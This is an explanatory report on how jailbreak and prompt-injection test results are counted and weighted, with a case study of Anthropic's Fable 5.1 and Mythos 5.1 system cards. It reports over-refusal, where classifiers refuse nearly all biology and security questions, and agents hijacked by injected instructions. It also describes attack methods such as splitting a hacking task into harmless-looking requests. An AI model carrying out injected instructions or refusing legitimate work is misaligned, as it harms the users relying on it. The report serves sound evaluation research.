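# How developers and regulators weight adversarial testing when they report on frontier AI models

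## What an adversarial test measures and what it means to weight one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Its developer usually publishes a policy on what the model may do, which rules out help with biological weapons, for example, and then tests how well the model follows it. The developer reports the results in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. Many of the results are compliance rates, meaning the share of responses to a named set of prompts that follow the policy. Researchers who study attacks often write that a model "complied" when it obeyed a harmful request, but such a response lowers the compliance rate as defined here.

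Some test prompts resemble everyday use. Others come from adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model break its rules. Red-teaming need not produce a number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single bad answer is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The developer can then fix it. Failure rates are harder to interpret, because they depend on which prompts are used and who they come from. The same model can keep to its policy 99.9% of the time on one set of prompts and 40% of the time on another, and both figures can be right.

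### Users and attackers

Most people who use a chatbot never ask for anything close to what its rules forbid. They ask about a rash or a spreadsheet, and when safeguards fail them, it is usually by refusing to help. Testers track this with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Without this measure, a model that refused everything would score perfectly on compliance, since "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe" (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*).

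A smaller group asks openly for something harmful, and a model that has learned to refuse such requests will usually do so. A jailbreaker may want the same thing but crafts the input to get past the safeguards. Such an input is called a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues built their benchmark for the industry consortium MLCommons around this difference. They give a model plain harmful requests, then the same requests rewritten with a known jailbreak technique. Because the harmful aim stays the same, the difference between the two rates of unsafe answers is an estimate of the technique's effect.

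Jailbreakers may use the same method for different reasons. In a survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 168 men and 60 women had tried a jailbreak, many of them to explore the chatbot's limits, to amuse themselves, or to get information it had refused to give them. Few developers would delay a release because people were amusing themselves. The same technique is more serious when someone uses it to plan an attack, but a count of successful jailbreaks does not distinguish between these uses.

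In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the user is innocent and often the victim. The user gives a job to an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser), and the attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the weakness to the fact that agents receive the developer's trusted instructions and the untrusted email or web page as one combined input. Refusing the user's request would not be a useful defence, because the request is legitimate.

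Some jailbreaks also unlock much more than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) distinguishes a one-off lapse, in which a model says something toxic, from a jailbreak that works like a recipe and keeps producing harmful, accurate information over the many exchanges a dangerous project would need. The second kind is called a universal jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more strictly, as a routine that turns any question into a prompt that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. A simple count of successful attacks may record a universal jailbreak as one success, the same as a one-off lapse.

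### What stands behind a rate

Every adversarial test rests on a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, skill, budget and number of tries. Security specialists have long sorted attacks this way, and NIST (2025) arranges its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Chouldechova and colleagues formalize the idea in three parts: a success criterion that defines which responses count as bad, a distribution of harmful goals from which the testers draw their prompts, and conditions that cover what the attacker can see, change and spend.

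On this account, an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, is an estimate of a probability that the threat model defines. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to a drug trial. Suppose 65% of trial patients on a new drug survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors care about how patients outside the trial would fare, and the trial figures are only evidence about that. Competent researchers would not compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teamers make similar comparisons fairly often.

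Every rate describes a reference population, which is a set of prompts or users. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. The wider figure is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly over the universe. For adversarial prompts, the wider universe is hard even to describe, since attackers choose whichever prompts work.

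Prompts labeled harmful may also not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" prompts about political activity from a widely cited jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, who had reported that attacks using them often succeeded despite OpenAI's policy. Answering the prompt would clearly violate that policy in only one case. Seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high attack success rate on such a set is weak evidence about safety.

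Somebody, or more often a program, then has to judge each response, and the choice of judge can affect the result more than anything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Attacks that used translation into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program counted any response without refusal phrases as a success. When a language model judged the same attacks by whether the answer was specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. They looked at 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped with it.

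A judge can be fairly accurate overall and still produce misleading attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true attack success rate is 50% for each of two systems. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%. Someone who read only the published figures would wrongly conclude that the first system is harder to break.

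The result of an adversarial test also depends on whether the attacker is static, working from a fixed set of prompts, or adaptive, adjusting to what the model does. CAISI's staff and UK AISI red-teamers measured the difference on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. They developed new prompt injections on some of the tasks in a simulated office and tried them on tasks they had held back. NIST reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The model is long obsolete, but the comparison remains useful because only the attacker varied. A low success rate for old attacks may mean only that the developer has seen them before.

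### Three kinds of weight

An adversarial result can carry weight in three ways, and people who disagree about whether developers give red-teaming enough weight may well be thinking of different ones.

A developer can average the adversarial test results with the other results into a single rate. Their weight is then the share of adversarial prompts in the set, whether or not anyone chose that share deliberately. A developer can instead report the adversarial rate separately, next to the rate for ordinary prompts. This sets no weight, so readers must decide how much a bad adversarial result should worry them.

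A developer can also make the result a condition for release. Clymer and colleagues describe how this might work for an imaginary developer, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in its setting. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team with a financial incentive to get around the safeguards then tries to obtain answers, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered over time. The developer uses these records to estimate uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the AI model that they could not do with other available tools. If evading the safeguards takes longer than the help is worth, most would-be attackers should give up. The developer compares the estimated risk with a threshold fixed beforehand and does not release the assistant if the risk is above it.

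No score on ordinary prompts can make up for a failure under such a rule. But the rule also allows the release of a model that barely meets the threshold, just as it does one that meets it easily. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by having the red team continue after release, so that the developer can repair a safeguard or restrict access before the estimated risk exceeds the threshold. The estimate depends on expert judgement about how many people would attempt serious harm and how long they would persist, and a threshold is no more reliable than those inputs.

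The kinds of weight can overlap. A system card may report the adversarial rate on its own line, and the same result may also determine whether the developer releases the model. Readers can't always tell from the card whether the result determined any decision.

### What averaging does to a bad result

Suppose a model keeps to its policy on 99.9% of ordinary prompts and 40% of adversarial ones. If adversarial prompts make up a share *w* of the test set, the pooled compliance rate is

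(1 − *w*) × 99.9% + *w* × 40%.

The table gives that rate for three values of *w*. It also shows how the rate would change if the developer doubled compliance under attack to 80%, or if the safeguards failed and compliance fell to zero. All the figures are invented.

| Adversarial share of the prompts | Pooled rate at 40% under attack | At 80% under attack | At 0% under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
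| 0.1% | 99.84% | 99.88% | 99.80% |
| 1% | 99.30% | 99.70% | 98.90% |
| 50% | 69.95% | 89.95% | 49.95% |

Every figure in the second column is for the same model. The figures fall from 99.84% to 69.95% because the mix of prompts changes.

In the top row, a total collapse of the safeguards lowers the pooled figure by 0.04 percentage points. A drop in compliance on ordinary prompts from 99.9% to 99.8% would lower it by 0.10 points. A developer trying to raise the pooled figure would therefore gain more from a small improvement on ordinary prompts than from preventing a total collapse of the safeguards.

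If one prompt in a thousand is adversarial, a 0.1% share accurately describes what happens to the average prompt. But harm is spread unevenly across prompts, and a pooled rate counts a leaked weapons protocol and a rude joke as one violation each. A half-and-half set reveals changes in the safeguards, but no real group of users sends that mix of prompts, so the resulting 69.95% doesn't describe anyone's experience of the model. Reporting separate rates avoids both problems but leaves no single number to quote.

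### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Say that each try succeeds with probability *p* and that the tries are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − *p*. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, that is, 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

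1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each try has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 92% chance in fifty. With a 1% chance per try, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that ninety tries give about 60%. The model is no weaker on the ninetieth try than on the first, but for the same model and request, a developer could report "99% compliance" based on a single try or "60% attack success" based on ninety.

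The rate's meaning therefore depends on the attack budget, which is the number of attempts, hours or dollars the attacker may use. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that was flawed because the budgets differed. Huang and colleagues had reported 89% success for their own attack on a version of Meta's Llama 2 and 31% for a rival attack. But their attack was scored on its best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival got only one response per request. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The rival may still be the weaker attack, but the two figures don't show whether it is.

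Even without skill, a user can sometimes get a harmful answer by repeating a request. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 openly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model. When they tried each request once, their language-model judge counted none of the answers as a success. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, half of the requests produced at least one answer that the judge scored as harmful. The true figure could be lower, because some of the outputs were incoherent or off the subject and the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake. Still, the line between a user who asks openly and a user who attacks is less firm than the definitions suggest, since someone who repeats an open request 100 times has as many attempts as an attacker with a budget of 100.

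The same arithmetic applies to a whole user base. If a failure occurs once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it, while a billion requests would produce about a thousand cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this gap by estimating how likely each test query is to draw out the bad behaviour and projecting how the largest of those probabilities grows with more queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

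### Why the formula overshoots

CAISI's staff repeated real prompt injection attacks to see how often they would succeed. The attacks tried to make an agent perform five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each of 25 independent attempts, fewer than one in a billion would have failed every time, and the success rate would have been practically 100%.

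The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If 24 attempts at one scenario have failed, the scenario is probably hard and the next attempt will probably fail too. The attempts are therefore not independent across the whole test, and putting an average success rate into the formula overstates the effect of repetition.

The percentage of attempts that succeed can differ widely from the percentage of scenarios broken, where a scenario counts as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. Suppose two models each face ten scenarios, with 25 attempts at each, and attacks on both succeed in 10% of attempts. Against the first model, every attempt has a 10% chance of success in every scenario, so the attacker can expect to break about 93% of the scenarios. Against the second, every attempt succeeds in one scenario and none succeed in the other nine, so the attacker breaks 10% of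 the scenarios.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general pattern from jailbreak attempts on several commercial models and one open-weight model, using 159 harmful prompts. For any single prompt, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average success rate across all prompts approaches 100% much more slowly, with the gap shrinking roughly as a power of the number of tries, because a small group of prompts very rarely succeeds. If the single-try chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of prompts that had not yet succeeded after *k* tries would be 1/(*k* + 1), or about 9% after ten tries. If every prompt had the average chance of 50%, that share would be about 0.1%. The open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, also fits this explanation,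 since every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of tries and its average rose faster than the others.

A tester cannot convert a per-attempt success rate into a per-scenario rate, or the reverse, without knowing how difficulty varies between scenarios. An adaptive attacker also uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise as the attempts go on. When it does, an estimate based on the first few attempts will be too low.

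The scenarios also differ in seriousness. NIST notes that stealing a user's files succeeded less often than the average task in its set but would do far more damage than sending a stray email. A per-scenario rate still counts each scenario equally.

### Questions to put to a published rate

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, document the evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether all of this is enough. Someone reading a finished system card, a law or a benchmark can use that advice and the arithmetic above to form a short set of questions.

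- What does the attacker want? It may be one offensive sentence, dependable help with a weapon over weeks of work, or control of somebody else's agent.
- What access does the attacker have? Some can only type into a chat window and some can plant text on a web page. An attacker who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can remove the guardrails outright, as Davies points out.
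- What does the attacker know? A static attacker brings yesterday's prompts, and an adaptive one studies the model in front of them.
- What is the attack budget? The novice that Clymer and colleagues have in mind has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on an attempt. In a public contest that NIST helped to analyse, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models.
- Which safeguards were on? Model-level safeguards are the refusals that a developer trains into the model. System-level safeguards are the classifiers, monitoring and access rules around it. Testers sometimes leave one out for convenience: Clymer and colleagues would not ban red-teamers' accounts during the main test, and would add the time that a ban costs an attacker afterwards.
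- What is the unit, and over which population? The rate may count responses, attempts, scenarios or harmful goals, and the prompts may come from real traffic or from people hired to find the worst case.
- What decision does the result affect? A developer may hold back the model, add a safeguard, limit who gets access, or publish the figure and release the model regardless.

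## Anthropic's system cards: separate rates for separate attackers

Anthropic publishes several compliance rates for its models rather than a single one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives one rate for people who openly ask for something harmful, others for simulated users who work up to it over a conversation, and several more for attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads. The hidden-instruction attacks fail more than 99% of the time in some tests and less than half the time in one.

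Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted, while Fable 5.1 is for everyone. Classifiers (programs that screen the traffic) block many requests to Fable 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and it matters a great deal for the prompt injection figures.

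Anthropic released the successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, again as one model with two sets of safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes the new card chapter by chapter. The card follows the same order as September's: cyber safeguards, harmful requests, then agents and prompt injection. The September rates are for the 5.1 models and may not hold for the new ones.

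### Which safeguards were on

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and it ran many of them with part of the protection switched off.

| Test | Attacker | Safeguards around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, in one message or a conversation | Plain or simulated user | Off, apart from a system prompt in the claude.ai runs |
| Malicious jobs for agents | Plain user | Off |
| Cyber safeguards | Automated attacker and hired testers | On |
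| Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark | Recorded attacks | Blocking classifiers on, injection probes off |
| Prompt injection in coding and computer use | Trained attacker | Blocking classifiers on, injection probes off and then on |
| Prompt injection in a web browser | Recorded attacks | Blocking classifiers on, other safeguards off and then on |

A run with the safeguards off measures only the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model. That is the right measurement for the people who train it, but it understates the protection around the finished product. Anthropic turned off all the safeguards in the tests of hacking ability for a different reason. Its risk assessment depends mainly on what the underlying model can do, and people with access to Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity get those same capabilities.

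### People who simply ask

To represent the weakest attacker in the card, testers use no special technique and send one message that is clearly harmful or breaks Anthropic's usage policy. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and Anthropic reports the share of responses that did not help with the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on the bare API, which programmers use to reach the model directly. It scored 99.53% on claude.ai, the consumer site, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) includes guidance on handling risky subjects. The added text therefore cut the share of harmful answers about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%.

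An ordinary claude.ai customer benefits from the system prompt. Someone with bad intentions can open an API account and omit it, so 94.67% is the better guide to what that person would encounter. In production, though, they would also face the real-time probes and monitoring that Anthropic excluded from this test.

Fable 5.1's API score was the lowest among the five recent Claude models in the comparison. Most of its gap to Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%, came from questions about illegal drugs. The model typically refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, such as how to make a dangerous practice safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic counted them as harmful because it deliberately grades strictly to see more kinds of failure. A LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, called the single-turn results a little worse but "basically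 fine". That seems right, but readers couldn't reach that verdict from the overall rate, because it gives a harm-reduction tip the same weight as help with an attack.

Alongside the harmful prompts, Anthropic runs a matching set of harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of them on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, so the system prompt added about one refusal per 300 harmless requests. These low rates don't show that over-refusal is nearly solved, because the tests ran with the classifiers off, and classifiers do much of the blocking for Fable-class models.

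Reports from outside this test suggest how poorly the 0% over-refusal rate reflects the experience of biologists and security engineers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the earlier Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. When Anthropic brought that model back after its withdrawal in June, it acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive security work than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5.

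Anthropic also tested agents with open requests. In Claude Code, its coding agent, it ran each prompt ten times. The model refused in 90.3% of runs on 61 malicious prompts and helped in 98.4% of runs on 61 permitted ones. When it controlled a simulated computer, the model refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks, compared with 93.75% for Opus 5. These prompts differ from the chat prompts, so the lower figures don't prove that the model is less strict as an agent.

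### Users who keep talking

For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aim and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes the messages as that user. A conversation counts as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.30% of single messages on the API, but only 60% of conversations passed. On claude.ai, 94% of conversations passed. Conversation length alone can't explain the drop on the API. If each reply independently had a 0.7% chance of going wrong, a conversation with 20 replies would still pass 87% of the time. The simulated user's tactics and a different marking scheme must account for much of the rest.

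The 60% is not an attack success rate, because the person in these conversations may be in distress, and the faults Anthropic lists reflect that. For example, the model acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or agreed too readily with someone's fear of seeking help, in answers that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. The figure is also imprecise. Its margin of 14 percentage points either way is consistent with a sample of about fifty conversations, and the 54% for the earlier Mythos 5 falls within that margin.

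In response to this test, Anthropic added language to the claude.ai system prompt before launch to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective, which partly corrected the problem. Developers who build on the API do not get this language, and Anthropic encourages them to write their own.

Other sets of test conversations come closer to simulating a jailbreaker. A new set on influence operations has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each, in which the user's deceptive purpose emerges gradually. Partial help counts as a failure. The model did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic exercise.

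The system prompt doesn't improve results in every area. On election integrity, the model passed 90% of conversations on the API and 88% on claude.ai, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic also warns against comparing areas, since each has its own marking scheme. The simulated user is persistent within a conversation but can't start over with a better plan.

### Attackers who want a cyberweapon

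Hacking is where Anthropic tests its full safeguards against people and programs that try to get around them. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. These classifiers caught every exchange in Anthropic's own collection of harmful exchanges.

Anthropic's internal attacker is a language model without safety training that plays the role of a human red-teamer. It can call the protected model up to 400 times per task, is told when a request has been blocked, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. The tasks, which include ransomware, data theft and exploiting real software flaws, run in a sealed environment where a program checks whether the attacker achieved its goal. This check is more reliable than a judge's opinion of whether an answer sounded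 dangerous. Anthropic ran the test eight times on each of four models and concluded that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. It had changed the tasks and checks since its earlier cards, so it retested the older models instead of reusing their scores.

Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks.

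Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed what the model did in all 11 sessions. In one, Fable 5.1 found a flaw and patched it. In the other ten, the testers split the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the purpose. Four of those ten sessions led to a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical parts.

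The number of successes in the same 74 hours therefore depends on what counts as one. The testers reported eleven. An attacker ended up with a working attack in four sessions, and Fable 5.1 clearly broke Anthropic's rules in none. Anthropic's count of zero is reasonable for judging whether the safeguards enforce the policy, but the four sessions are harder to dismiss when judging what an attacker can get, since a real attacker could use a second model too.

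The question then is how much uplift Fable 5.1 provided. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. That may well be true, and running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would test it.

Because Anthropic judges breaks against its own policy, the count can also change when the policy does. Anthropic now lets the general public use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it did not allow with Fable 5. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 on 24 files with known flaws. The attacker got the model to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but it got no working exploits. Anthropic counts neither the identified flaws nor the inputs as breaks under its current policy, though some of the same answers might have counted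 as breaks under the older one.

Gray Swan's attacker also asked the model 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions in conversation and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. These are good results, but zero successes on 100 harmful questions don't rule out a low success rate. If the true rate were 3%, an attacker would still get nothing from 100 questions about 5% of the time.

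### Prompt injections collected in advance

For prompt injection, Anthropic starts with a benchmark that Gray Swan built with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers. Gray Swan took the attacks from its public competitions, in which people try to hijack AI agents, then removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that transferred well between models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, in which the attacker wants an irreversible outcome, such as leaked private data, deleted files or an unintended payment.

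A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 1.0% chance of at least one success. After fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. The Claude models ran without their special protection against prompt injection, while the others may have had extra safeguards on, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Anthropic.

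However, the attacks are static. Contestants usually tailor them to the models in the competition, which then do worse on the benchmark, so Anthropic reports only models that were not competition targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that every figure measures how well old attacks transfer to models the contestants never tried to break.

The benchmark also changes between cards. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far. Opus 5 then took the lead with 2.0% after fifteen attempts, ahead of Fable 5 at 2.8%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September card lists the same two models at 4.8% and 6.5%. Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its set, and Anthropic for the first time required outside testers to leave the blocking classifiers on. A reader who compared Fable 5.1's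 1.0% with the 2.0% first published for Opus 5 would conclude that the risk had halved, but on the September set it fell by almost four-fifths, from 4.8%.

### An attacker trained on the test

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and it tests coding agents with a stronger attacker, Gray Swan's Shade. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human red-teamers. Gray Swan trains it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the same scenarios against the new models, with 200 attempts at each scenario.

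Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When prompt injection probes inspected material before the model acted on it, those figures fell to 2.05% and 18 scenarios.

Gray Swan then trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and broke 38 scenarios. With the probes, it succeeded in 12.80% of attempts but still broke 36 scenarios.

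The table shows how three models did against each attacker, with the injection probes off and extended thinking on.

| Attacker | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacks, chance of success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| First Shade attacker, share of attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% | 9.70% |
| Stronger Shade attacker, share of attempts | 56.87% | 90.93% | 86.87% |

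Opus 5 is easier to hijack than Fable 5.1 in the top and bottom rows, but harder in the middle row. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% between the two versions of Shade, with the same scenarios and budget. A buyer who chose Opus 5 for its low rate against the first attacker would have learned very little about how well it resists a stronger one.

In computer use, where the agent works through a screen with a mouse and keyboard, Shade did much worse. Two of its 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, in two of 14 scenarios, with or without the probes. For web browsing, Anthropic again used recorded attacks, which it had developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7, and tried each of 110 scenarios ten times. Without the extra safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, in ten scenarios. None succeeded with auto mode, which adds the probes and a classifier that can stop the agent's actions. Anthropic's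 browser product always runs the probes, so no customer uses the weaker configuration.

### When an older model answers

Many of the successful attacks recorded for Fable 5.1 were actually against Opus 4.8, because the cyber classifier often classified the coding scenarios as hacking and rerouted the requests to that model. In the test with the first Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 wrote 95% of the valid responses. The attack succeeded in 9.77% of those and in none of the remaining 369, which Fable 5.1 wrote.

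The stronger attacker's results show the same pattern. About 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, the older model, and every successful attack came from one of its answers. That implies the attacker succeeded on nearly 90% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, and none of those attacks succeeded.

The 56.87% rate describes the whole product, in which a classifier decides which of two models does the work. This is the relevant figure for a programmer whose agent may delete the wrong files. It is a poor measure of whether Anthropic's training has made the newest model harder to hijack, because it would change if the company adjusted the classifier and left both models alone.

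The perfect record on direct answers may also overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier does not choose requests at random. Those it let through may have been the ones least related to hacking, where the injected instruction was perhaps easier to resist. Finding out how Fable 5.1 would have handled the rest would require running it on all the scenarios with the fallback off. Anthropic's new rule for outside testers prevents Gray Swan from doing this, though Anthropic could do it in-house. The record is still evidence of improvement, because the same attacker succeeded directly against Fable 5 and Opus 5.

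Oddly, a safeguard against malicious users can expose innocent ones to prompt injection, and Anthropic writes that it is working on how its classifiers interact. In the browser test, the session fell back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 in about 16% of attempts, which produced 21 of the 29 successes. Attacks succeeded roughly 12% of the time when an older model took over and under 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 stayed in charge. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks rarely worked with or without a fallback, 23% of runs fell back and the success rates were nearly equal, with one success in 1,653 fallback runs and four in 5,471 direct ones.

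Outside groups that test capabilities have had the same problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a blend. Anthropic's comparison table in *Claude Fable 5.2* likewise gives the newer model's scores with safeguards on unless noted otherwise. For prompt injection, Anthropic publishes the split between direct and fallback answers in the text, but its tables list only the combined rate under Fable 5.1's name.

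### Attempts and broken scenarios

Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios broken, which makes it possible to test the independence formula, which treats all scenarios as equally hard. The fourth column of the table gives the number of scenarios that would break on average if the formula held.

| Test on Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Attempts per scenario | Broken scenarios, by the formula | Broken scenarios, observed |
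|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Shade attacker | 9.26% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 31 |
| The same, with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 39 of 40 | 18 |
| Stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 38 |
| The same, with probes | 12.80% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 36 |
| Browser attacks | 2.64% | 10 | 26 of 110 | 10 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 |

For the first Shade attacker, the formula gives each scenario less than a one-in-100-million chance of withstanding 200 attempts. Nine of the 40 scenarios did, which suggests that difficulty varied widely among them, as it did in the tests by CAISI's staff.

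The formula fits the computer-use result, but with only two successes it was almost certain to. It also fits the Gray Swan benchmark, where five successes in 7,124 runs give predicted success rates of 0.7% for ten attempts and about 1.1% for fifteen, almost exactly what Anthropic reports. Successes this rare are too few to show which scenarios are easy, so a good fit at fifteen attempts doesn't justify extending the formula to a thousand.

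The probes also look more effective when results are counted by attempt than by scenario. Against the stronger attacker, they stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but kept only two more scenarios from being broken. They would seriously hinder an attacker who gets one chance at one victim, but would make little difference to one who gets 200.

### Is the threat model permissive?

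Anthropic says the coding and computer-use tests reflect "a deliberately permissive threat model". Shade trains on the same scenarios it will face in the test and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers typically have neither advantage, because they don't know the target's set-up and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

The argument about knowledge is largely sound, because an attacker who plants text in a code repository usually can't see which task the victim's agent will be doing when it reads that text. But Claude Code is a public product, so an attacker can practice on a copy with projects like the victim's, which limits the advantage.

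The argument about repeated attempts is weaker. The same card explains prompt injection with the example of an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. That attacker gets a thousand chances without approaching anyone twice. The large budget affects how many scenarios break, but it isn't the main reason for the high rates. The 12.80% figure is an average over single attempts, so about one attempt in eight got past both the model and the probes.

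In another respect, the test is harder for the attacker than a real attack would be. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and did not let it practise on Fable 5.1 before the test. A well-funded attacker could buy access to Fable 5.1 on the day of its release and practise on it. The large improvement from the first Shade to the second shows how much additional training can achieve, and nothing suggests that the second has reached the limit.

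"Permissive" therefore fairly describes what the attacker knows about the scenarios, but it is doubtful as a description of the rest. The 56.87% probably overstates how often a typical planted instruction works today, but it should not be taken as a worst case. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker "a useful stress test" and plans to make it the main coding benchmark in future cards, which will at least make it harder for defences that only stop old attacks to score well.

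### How the results count towards release

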